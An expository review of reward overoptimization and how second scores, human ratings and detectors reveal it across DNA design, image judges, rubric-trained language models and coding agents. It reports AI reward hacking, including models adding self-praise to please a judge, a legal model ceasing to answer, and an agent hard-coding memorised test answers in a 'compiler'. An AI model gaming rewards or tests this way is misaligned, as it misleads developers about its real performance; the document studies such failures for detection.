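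A metric can affect a system without directly choosing its outputs, for example by selecting its training data. Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of a small language model on translations, three on examples selected by different metrics and one on a random sample. Selection improved scores on nearly every metric, but each of the three metrics used for selection gave its highest score to the copy trained on its own examples. The results therefore support using a metric to select data but can't show which metric works best.

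### Another kind of measurement

Two activity predictors trained on the same kind of experiment may both miss what that experiment fails to capture. Wang and colleagues therefore added three checks that don't predict activity. The first is a classifier that predicts whether proteins in the cell can reach the DNA, as they should if an enhancer is active. The second, the 3-mer correlation, compares how often each three-letter string appears in the generated DNA and in the most active 0.1% of the dataset. The third is the approximate log-likelihood of the generated sequences under the pre-trained model.

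| Model | Held-out activity | Accessible | 3-mer correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 | −261 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.065 | −266 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 | −264 |
| DRAKES, shorter backpropagation | 6.17 | 95.9% | 0.569 | −278 |
| DRAKES, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 | −281 |

The disagreement is sharpest for classifier guidance, which raised the held-out predicted activity from 0.17 to 3.30. Yet the accessibility classifier labeled none of its sequences accessible, and they were no more like natural enhancers than before. At least one of the predictors must be badly wrong about these sequences.

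Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raised the held-out activity but lowered the other three measures. The log-likelihood under the pre-trained model fell to −281, which is lower than the −277 that any sequence would get from a model choosing all 200 letters at random. The likelihood comparison favours the penalised version by design, because the KL penalty directly discourages unlikely sequences. Accessibility and the 3-mer correlation are fairer tests, and both also favour the penalised version.

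The version with shorter backpropagation is harder to judge. It followed the gradient through 25 generation steps instead of 50. It scored higher than the standard version on activity and accessibility but lower on 3-mer correlation and likelihood. Correlation and likelihood measure resemblance to natural DNA, so a new type of enhancer that worked would also score low on them. Only a laboratory test could show whether the sequences are better or overoptimized.

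In a second task, the model designs proteins that must fold into a given shape, and the reward predicts how stable they are. The held-out reward model was trained on all the proteins in the dataset, including some left out of the nominal one's training data. The unpenalised model scored higher than the penalised one on the nominal reward, 0.83 to 0.70, but their held-out scores were nearly the same, at 1.11 and 1.10. Wang and colleagues see less overoptimization by this measure than in the DNA task, and suggest that the split works better because proteins differ more from one another than enhancers do.

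However, the held-out reward did not reveal a serious failure. The researchers checked the proteins' shapes with ESMFold, a separate model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Only 34% of the unpenalised model's proteins came within 2 ångströms of the required shape, compared with 92% of the penalised model's. Better stability data would not necessarily have revealed the failure, because a protein can be stable in the wrong shape.

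### Ensembles with common faults

Combining several reward models, either as the training reward or as the check, may help without fully solving the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time and compared the resulting summaries with ordinary ones, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. With best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pre-training seeds raised it to 90.0%.

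Correlated errors limit the benefit. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ this is 0.84 for five models, and it never drops below 0.8 however many models are added. Some ensembles that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews need less compute because they use several scoring layers on one shared network. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the layers' errors would be highly correlated, since all the layers rely on the same pre-training.

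Reinforcement learning exposed faults that the reward models shared. A chatbot fine-tuned to be helpful came to give about 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When a summarization model was fine-tuned for quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers. These changes occurred with both the ensemble and its individual members, because all the members gave such outputs high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning moving outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

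The judge could have the same problem, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The researchers therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell more clearly as the KL divergence grew. The larger T5 model was the most accurate of the reward models on ordinary summaries, but it still underestimated how much reinforcement learning had damaged the outputs.

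### Estimating the correlation

Best-of-$n$ gives a first estimate of the correlation without any human ratings. In the best-of-100 example, the held-out gain divided by the nominal gain is $(1+\rho)/2$, so $\rho$ is twice this ratio, minus 1. The next table applies this formula to the gains that Eisenstein and colleagues report for best-of-64 summaries and best-of-32 chatbot answers. The values of $\rho$ are calculated here and don't appear in the paper.

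| Task and reward model size | Ratio, new fine-tuning seed | Implied $\rho$ | Ratio, new pre-training seed | Implied $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Chatbot, 220 million | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot, 3 billion | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

In the second row, the ratio for a new pre-training seed stays at 0.76 for every number of samples from 2 to 64, as the simple model predicts, so the model describes this selection process well. But the formula for $\rho$ assumes that genuine quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores. If error accounts for a share $s$ of the variance, the ratio becomes $1 - s(1-\rho)$. A ratio of 0.76 then implies a $\rho$ of 0.04 if $s$ is a quarter, and 0.70 if $s$ is four fifths. The ratio measures how strongly the two scores agree,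 but it doesn't measure how much of that agreement comes from shared error.

Models that never used the nominal reward provide a useful comparison. Pombal and colleagues first compared a large translation model with a smaller one, both using ordinary decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on the better translation for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers compared the smaller model's ordinary translations with those selected using COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and for about a third of sentences the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. Even where the chrF score didn't change, the COMET score tended to rise. Such a shift suggests that selection has inflated the COMET scores, although errors in chrF could contribute.

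Pombal and colleagues use this idea to correct the scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, learns to predict COMET from several other metrics on translations that no metric influenced. It then replaces COMET's scores for the affected system with these predictions. In the main test, MINTADJUST agreed with human rankings as well as COMET did over all comparisons (0.83) and slightly better against the strongest systems (0.685 versus 0.678). Some other combinations of metrics did better, reaching 0.87 over all comparisons. The other metrics may share COMET's errors, which would limit how much any such correction can recover.

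With human ratings or laboratory measurements on the same scale as the rewards, a developer can estimate the errors directly. The obvious method is to subtract the rating from both scores and correlate the differences. But any noise in the rating then enters both differences. If that noise has the same variance as the scorers' errors, two scorers with independent errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5. Two separate sets of ratings, $h_1$ and $h_2$, avoid this. If their noise is independent,

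$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1-h_1,\;r_2-h_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_1-h_1,\;r_1-h_2)=\mathrm{Var}(e_1).$$

The variance of $e_2$ follows in the same way, and the three quantities together give $\rho$.

The developer should make this estimate on the fine-tuned model's outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank summaries as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pre-training. A correlation measured before fine-tuning may therefore no longer apply. Even an up-to-date correlation doesn't reveal errors that affect every output equally. Suppose a fine-tuned chatbot writes every answer as a list, and both reward models overrate lists by one point. Both average rewards are one point too high, but the correlation between the errors doesn't change. To detect this, the developer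 has to collect ratings before and after fine-tuning and compare their average rise with that of the held-out reward.

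## How is the second score checked against human judgement?

A second score is useful only if it agrees with human judgements of the fine-tuned model's outputs. To check this, a developer asks people to judge a sample of outputs and compares their judgements with the score. The result depends heavily on which outputs are sampled.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a gate such as LLaVA decides whether each picture contains a dog, and people then look at the same pictures. Call a picture valid if people find a dog in it. Precision is the share of passed pictures that are valid, and recall is the share of valid pictures that pass. The F1 score combines them:

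$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the gate and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept its own totals of yeses and noes but assigned them to pictures at random. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

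Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the output that people prefer, so random guessing gets 0.5. It suits scores better than it suits yes-or-no answers. For a gate, each pair has one valid and one invalid picture, and a tie counts as half.

In this invented example, a gate passes 90% of valid pictures and 10% of invalid ones. It checks 400 pictures from an overoptimized model and 400 from the pre-trained model. The last column shows results for a useless gate that passes everything.

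| | Overoptimized model | Pre-trained model | Pre-trained model, useless gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, passed | 90 | 351 | 390 |
| Valid, rejected | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| Invalid, passed | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Invalid, rejected | 270 | 9 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

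The working gate has the same error rates on both models, but its F1 is higher on the pre-trained model and its kappa is much lower, because both measures depend on the proportion of pictures that are valid. The useless gate has the highest F1 of all because F1 doesn't count correct rejections of invalid pictures. A developer should therefore report separately how often the gate rejects valid outputs and how often it passes invalid ones.

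### An F1 score of 1.0

Uehara and colleagues reported an F1 of 1.0 for LLaVA when they compared its answers with those of human evaluators on Stable Diffusion images made from prompts such as "dog" and "cat". Their appendix doesn't give the number of images.

A small test with no errors is weak evidence that a gate is accurate. If the gate's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$ (the rule of three). A gate that makes no errors in 30 checks could still have an error rate of up to about 10%, and one that makes none in 300 could have a rate of up to about 1%.

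To put an upper limit on how often invalid images pass, $n$ must count only the invalid images in the test, and there may have been very few. LLaVA rejected none of the 400 images from the pre-trained model in the checkpoint comparison, so Stable Diffusion probably draws the requested animal almost every time. On such images, a gate that passed everything would also have an F1 close to 1.0. LLaVA doesn't pass everything, since it rejected 389 of the 400 images at checkpoint 4. But the F1 score alone can't show how many images without the right animal it lets through.

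The test images also came from ordinary Stable Diffusion, but the gate is used on images from a model fine-tuned for aesthetic score. A gate that never confuses dogs with cats in ordinary images may still mistake shadows in a glowing landscape for a dog, and the test could reveal this only if it included such landscapes.

### Correcting for an imperfect gate

If a developer knows the gate's error rates, the true share of valid outputs follows from the share that passed. Let $a$ be the share of valid images that pass, $b$ the share of invalid images that pass, and $v$ the true share of valid images. The observed pass rate is $q = av + b(1-v)$, so

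$$v = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

At checkpoint 4, 11 of 400 images passed. Suppose LLaVA passes every valid image but also 2% of invalid ones. Then the share of valid images is $v = (0.0275-0.02)/0.98 \approx 0.0077$, or about 3 images in 400, and the other 8 passed by mistake. The model has failed at its task either way, but the average aesthetic score of the images that passed, 7.27, would then come mostly from pictures without the right animal.

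The same fault hardly matters at checkpoint 3, where about 349 of the 350 images that passed would be valid. Even if LLaVA passed 20% of invalid images, about 338 would be valid. If the wrongly passed images had typical scores, the gated mean would fall from 6.48 to about 6.25, and checkpoint 3 would still rank below checkpoint 2.

Wrongful rejections can matter more for a model whose images are mostly valid. If LLaVA rejected 5% of valid images, checkpoint 3 would have had about 368 valid images instead of 350. But LLaVA rejected none of the 400 images at checkpoint 2. If they were all valid, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate of wrongful rejections, at least for images like those.

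Estimating $b$ precisely enough for checkpoint 4 would take a lot of work. Even if a test found no errors on 100 invalid images, $b$ could still be as high as 3%, which is enough to explain all 11 passes. Looking at the 11 images would be much easier.

### How well automatic judges agree with people

Most second scores for images come from reward models or from general-purpose models that can look at pictures. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, measured how well both kinds agree with people. They generated pairs of images with 14 open text-to-image models, and more than 40 AI researchers compared the images on a five-point scale. The raters gave an overall judgement and also rated six separate qualities, such as style and anatomy. These are some of the results for the overall judgement:

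| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.176 | 0.461 |
| PickScore | 0.164 | 0.498 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.140 | 0.407 |
| HPSv2 | 0.133 | 0.398 |
| ImageReward | 0.128 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.063 | 0.286 |

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that automatic judges align well with humans overall, but people agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with them. When college students rated some of the same pairs as the researchers, the kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across the rating categories, and the correlation from 0.75 to 0.88. The five-point scale may explain part of the low kappas, because ordinary kappa treats "slightly better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement. But the automatic judges were also well below the students on correlation, where near misses still count towards agreement.

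It is easier for a gate to check only for an object, since all the general-purpose models agreed with people most closely on whether the images contained the requested objects. In a separate test, the models had trouble telling normal human bodies from distorted ones, which people do easily. A judge of this kind might well miss other errors in anatomy, such as a fifth leg on a dog.

Judges can also give higher scores for changes that have nothing to do with the prompt. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 images whose match to their prompts varied from poor to good. They altered the images without changing the content shown, and asked eight models to score how well each image matched its prompt. The table gives two of these judges' average scores for the 100 animal images.

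| Change to the image | LLaVA-1.5-13B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Increased brightness | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| The words "Reference Image" added | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One keyword from the prompt added | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| The whole prompt added | 1.74 | 0.72 |
| Boxes drawn around the objects | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Writing the prompt on the picture more than doubled the score LLaVA gave, and drawing boxes raised GPT-4o's by 78%. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Hwang and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 mini to ignore superficial changes, but this hardly helped. Adding a black border raised its scores by 10.4% with the normal instructions and by 10.1% with the warning.

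Fine-tuning on an aesthetic score may well produce brighter pictures, though it probably won't produce pictures with the prompt written on them. Hwang and colleagues found that increased brightness alone raised LLaVA's score for animals by 15%. They asked LLaVA for a score, so we can't tell from this result how often it would wrongly answer yes as a gate. The result is still a reason for the developer to measure LLaVA's errors again after fine-tuning.

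Accuracy also varies with the type of prompt. Kim and colleagues tested their near-miss correction, TextNorm, on TIA2, an image benchmark with three sets of prompts. Three annotators judged each image by majority vote. The table shows pairwise accuracy within prompts on each set, in per cent.

| Score | Varied prompts | Counting objects | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1 | 59.5 | 71.7 |
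| BLIP-2 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
| PickScore | 74.7 | 73.1 | 78.5 |
| TextNorm | 78.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 |

ImageReward beats PickScore on varied prompts but is much worse at counting. A developer who wants pictures of exactly three dogs would learn little from its average accuracy. TextNorm comes first on every set, but Kim and colleagues adjusted its settings on the same benchmark, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

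### Does accuracy predict behaviour under optimisation?

A scorer can be very accurate on ordinary outputs and still give poor results when outputs are optimised against it. In the best-of-100 example with normally distributed errors, pairwise accuracy is only 75%, yet the winners' genuine reward averages 1.77. When the errors are instead rare but of size 10, pairwise accuracy is 99%, but the winners average only about 1.1. Pairwise accuracy depends on how many pairs are ranked wrongly, so a few outputs with large errors barely lower it, even though optimisation favours those outputs.

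It therefore helps to look at the highest-scoring outputs separately. On the varied prompts in TIA2, ImageReward had the higher pairwise accuracy, but PickScore did better among the five top-scoring images per prompt, with an average precision of 0.779 compared with ImageReward's 0.755. Average precision measures how many of the top images match the prompt and how high they rank.

Higher accuracy went with better results when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. They compared models trained on TextNorm with models trained on ImageReward or PickScore, and three annotators judged the images. With supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring images, the TextNorm models won about twice as many comparisons as they lost on matching the prompt, and their image quality was about the same or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, they did even better on matching the prompt, but their image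 quality was worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the TIA2 annotators had mainly judged the match to the prompt, so training on a score that agrees closely with their ratings can still lower image quality.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that, for language models, a reward model's validation loss (its error on preference data kept out of training) was a poor guide to overoptimization. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. They trained five nominal reward models with 44 million parameters on the same 46,000 prompts, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-$n$, while others with lower losses did. The five losses were nearly equal, so this result doesn't show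 that large differences in loss are uninformative. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores.

The five reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, as Eisenstein and colleagues' did. When Coste and colleagues optimised the models' average prediction, the variance between the predictions almost tripled. Penalising the disagreement helped. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency, best-of-$n$ still overoptimized the average, but it did not overoptimize the lowest prediction or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

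*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model optimised against it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes, and accuracy alone could fail to reveal overoptimization. The correlation's strength depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. With a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt worked better than adding prompts. This makes sense for best-of-$n$, which chooses among many responses to the same prompt.

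Better test data can make accuracy more informative. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* compares a new benchmark, RewardMATH, with the widely used RewardBench. Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the results of optimised language models, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. RewardMATH compares each correct solution with several wrong ones and keeps other differences between them small. If wrong solutions were usually longer, for example, a reward model could do well just by preferring short answers.

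Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They recommend comparing responses that differ as little as possible except in correctness, making many comparisons, and using responses from a variety of models. They also found that test designs that tracked the degree of overoptimization extremely closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. They therefore advise using overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

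### Choosing outputs for people to rate

The developer should sample outputs from both the fine-tuned and the pre-trained model, as when estimating how far two scorers share errors. Raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which model produced each one or what score it received. They should also rate every quality that the genuine reward includes, so that a gain in one quality can't hide a loss in another, as could have happened with TextNorm.

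One rating per output is often not enough, because typical agreement between human annotators is 60–75%, according to Coste and colleagues. If each rater were right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three raters would be right 84% of the time. Adding raters wouldn't correct a mistake that most people make.

Outputs on which the nominal reward and the second score disagree deserve extra attention. Suppose the two scores roughly agree on 3,600 of 4,000 outputs and disagree on the other 400. The developer has people rate 100 from each group, and they find 4 poor outputs where the scores agree and 60 where they disagree. The raw total of 64 in 200 would suggest that 32% are poor. Weighting each group by its real size gives

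$$0.9\times 0.04 + 0.1\times 0.60 = 0.096,$$

or 9.6%. This estimate is only slightly more precise than one from 200 outputs chosen at random. The main benefit is that the developer gets 64 failures to study instead of about 19. The group where the scores agree still needs ratings, because a mistake that both scorers make will usually be there.

### Combining human and automatic scores

Human ratings are accurate but few, while automatic scores are plentiful but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines them. Suppose the second score $s$ covers $N$ outputs, and people have rated $n$ others from the same model, chosen at random. If $h_i$ is the human rating of output $x_i$, the estimate of the average human rating is

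$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i - s(x_i)\bigr),$$

where the $\tilde x_j$ are the unrated outputs. The first term is the average automatic score, and the second corrects it by the average difference between people and the score. On average the result is right however biased the score is. If the developer has oversampled some outputs, the second term needs the same kind of weighting as before.

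For example, the gate from the first table might pass 30% of 4,000 unrated pictures from the overoptimized model. Among 200 rated pictures, it might pass 31% while people accept 26%. The estimated share of valid pictures would then be $0.30 + (0.26-0.31) = 0.25$. With the error rates in the table, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the 200 human ratings alone. Reaching 2.3 points without the gate would take about 350 ratings.

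A second score that follows human ratings poorly saves fewer ratings, and the correction can add more noise than it removes. A developer can limit this by multiplying $s$ by a constant $\lambda$ in both sums, which leaves the estimate unbiased. With many unrated outputs and the best choice of $\lambda$, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times what it would be with human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, which is about PickScore's correlation with the AI researchers, the developer needs 25% fewer ratings for the same precision, and at 0.9 the developer needs 81% fewer.

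The correction applies only to the model that produced the rated outputs, so a later checkpoint needs new ratings. If a developer has people rate 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest average, that average is probably too high, for the same reason as in best-of-$n$. A new set of ratings for that checkpoint removes this bias.

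## What does a second score reveal in language models trained on judges, rubrics and tests?

Developers of recent language models often replace the reward model learned from human preferences with a language model that grades each answer against written criteria, or with software tests that the answer has to pass. People can read the criteria and tests, so these nominal rewards are easier to inspect than a learned one, but a model can still score well on them without doing the task. Most of the training runs below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

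### Adding a known bias to a judge

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model acts as a judge and scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. Such judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell why a score went up. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. Their nominal reward is

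$$r(x) = s(x) + 0.5\,b(x).$$

Here $s$ is an ordinary judge's score, called the clean reward, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. If the clean reward runs from 0 to 1, a mediocre answer with the feature gets as much reward as a perfect answer without it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: favoured words or phrases, a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

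The clean score is one of the two terms in the nominal reward, so the model was trained on it. That makes it a modified reward rather than a held-out one. The reward gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus.

Wang and colleagues place the start of the split between the two scores at the first step where the gap and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers both pass a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. The table gives the most common result and the range, along with the estimate from a detector that doesn't use the clean score.

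| Run | Split (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, favoured phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |

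The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps before any run had split, compares the odds of finding the feature in a good answer with the odds of finding it in a poor one. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, so training for quality discouraged it, and the model took over 450 steps to exploit it. Features that were about equally common in good and poor answers spread much sooner. With only six runs, this explanation is tentative. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs that never split to the rarity of their features, and rarity could also explain some of the delay in the others.

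These steps mark the spread of a feature rather than the start of overoptimization. The gap widens with every answer that earns the bonus, even if the clean score is still rising. Wang and colleagues report that the clean score later levelled off or fell while the nominal reward kept climbing, but their method of identifying these steps doesn't require that.

The gap also can't reveal the clean judge's faults, because both scores share them. To find out whether the models had become worse, the researchers tested them on outside benchmarks. IFBench tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers.

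| Added bias | VerInstruct model: IFBench | VerInstruct model: Arena-Hard | HealthBench model: HealthBench | HealthBench model: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

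All three biased VerInstruct models ended up worse at following instructions than before training. On HealthBench, only the self-praising model fell below its starting point. The other two missed most of the gain that unbiased training would have brought, but a developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen no harm.

Arena-Hard would have been a poor second score here. The self-praising VerInstruct model scores higher on it than the model trained without an added bias, despite scoring almost 10 points lower on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also rewards some of the habits that the training reward encouraged.

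### Finding the split without the clean score

Outside an experiment like this, a developer has no clean score. Wang and colleagues therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that works from the prompts, rubrics, answers and nominal scores logged at each training step. It has tools for reading answers, counting phrases and running its own calculations. It compares early answers with late ones, generates a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the shortcut spread.

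The better of two versions was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the VerInstruct format run, where the shortcut spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps. Qwen3-4B had trouble producing this format, succeeding only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Given the same logs, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on which model it ran on. Its worst errors were estimates that were too early, such as placing the HealthBench self-praise split at step 158 instead of 460 with one model.

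Two simpler monitors each looked at 16 steps one at a time, reading three answers and the model's reasoning at each step. Both failed to raise an alarm in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the nominal score did not make it more accurate. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal on its own, and the problem becomes visible only when more and more answers end that way.

Every run in this comparison contained an exploited bias, so the results can't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm on a run without one. Each run also had only one shortcut, which was fairly conspicuous. Even so, the second version of RHDA misidentified the shortcut in the HealthBench phrase run as self-praise, although it came within 15 steps of the correct step.

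### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a nominal reward that ignores correctness, so accuracy is a held-out reward. The nominal reward counts citations, legal jargon and words. It converts each count to standard deviations from the starting model's average, caps the result at 3, and adds the three results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The training questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems, and the model was prompted to put its answer at the end.

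Sahoo and Shenk measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints. The number of correct answers is calculated from the accuracy.

| Step | Nominal reward | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 of 84 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 of 84 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 of 84 |

The two scores move in opposite directions, but the first interval is weak evidence of this. A difference of five answers could easily be chance, and the nominal reward, which comes from a single training batch at each step, hardly changed. The drop from 42 to 28 is more convincing, at about 2.2 standard errors if the two tests are treated as independent. Unlike the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' work, accuracy didn't rise at first, which makes sense because this nominal reward doesn't depend on correctness.

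The comparison before and after the full 476 steps is much clearer. It uses 320 other questions that were not in the training data. The counts and signed scores below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |
| Accuracy, counting no answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
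| Signed score: +1 right, −1 wrong, 0 no answer | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model almost never gave an answer. The nominal reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens, which is shorter than 308 words. Responses grew until they reached the cut-off, and the answer was supposed to come last. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of room to give one. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the same model with a higher limit would help to show which.

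The result depends heavily on the choice of second score. Ordinary accuracy fell by 43 points, but the signed score that Sahoo and Shenk tracked during training stayed close to zero, because a model that stops answering gives fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. Accuracy on answered questions rose, but this rise is unreliable. It rests on 35 answers, and on the smaller set of 84 questions the same measure fell from 54% to 20%, with only five answers after training.

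Two other checks failed to detect overoptimization. The first scored how lawyerly a response looks, but the score depended almost entirely on length and rose from 0.84 to 0.98 along with the nominal reward. The second tested whether citations have a plausible form. All 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Finding out which of the cases exist would require searching a legal database.

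This study is a short workshop paper with one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so it doesn't support broad generalisations. The reward was designed to leave out correctness, whereas most rewards that developers use have at least some connection with the goal. Accuracy clearly fell in this run, with 141 questions going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. But the size of the collapse probably depends on the length limit, and the study can't show how often a realistic reward would lead to anything similar.

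### Visible and hidden tests

When a model trains on software tests, or an agent keeps revising a program until the tests pass, the nominal reward is the share of tests passed. Other tests of the same requirements can serve as a held-out reward if neither training nor revision uses them. Storing the expected outputs of the original tests raises a program's pass rate on those tests but not on held-out tests with different inputs.

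The simplest comparison keeps the tests the same and changes how strictly the evaluator applies them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four open models trained for 500 steps on 1,461 competitive programming problems. The reward came from an evaluator with exploitable leaks, plus a small reward for format, and a strict evaluator was used only for auditing. Both evaluators apply the same test cases to the same programs, so the difference between the two pass rates comes only from the leaks. A program with an error that the tests don't cover still passes both.

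In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) changed the tests instead. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time. For a database, they might test selecting, joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. The agents could run the visible tests and revise their code as often as their budget allowed, which is a form of search, like best-of-$n$, rather than training.

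Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. With Claude Code, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies, so it passed at most 57% of the hidden tests. The gap tended to be larger on longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More searching didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

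Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, arguing that a correct program would pass both sets. The hidden tests are fair, since the reference programs pass them, but they are also harder than the visible ones. A programmer who had never seen the visible tests could easily write features that work separately but fail when combined. The gap was also larger for weaker models, which fits lack of skill as well as cheating. A hidden test shows that the visible score overstates how well the program works, but it doesn't identify the cause.

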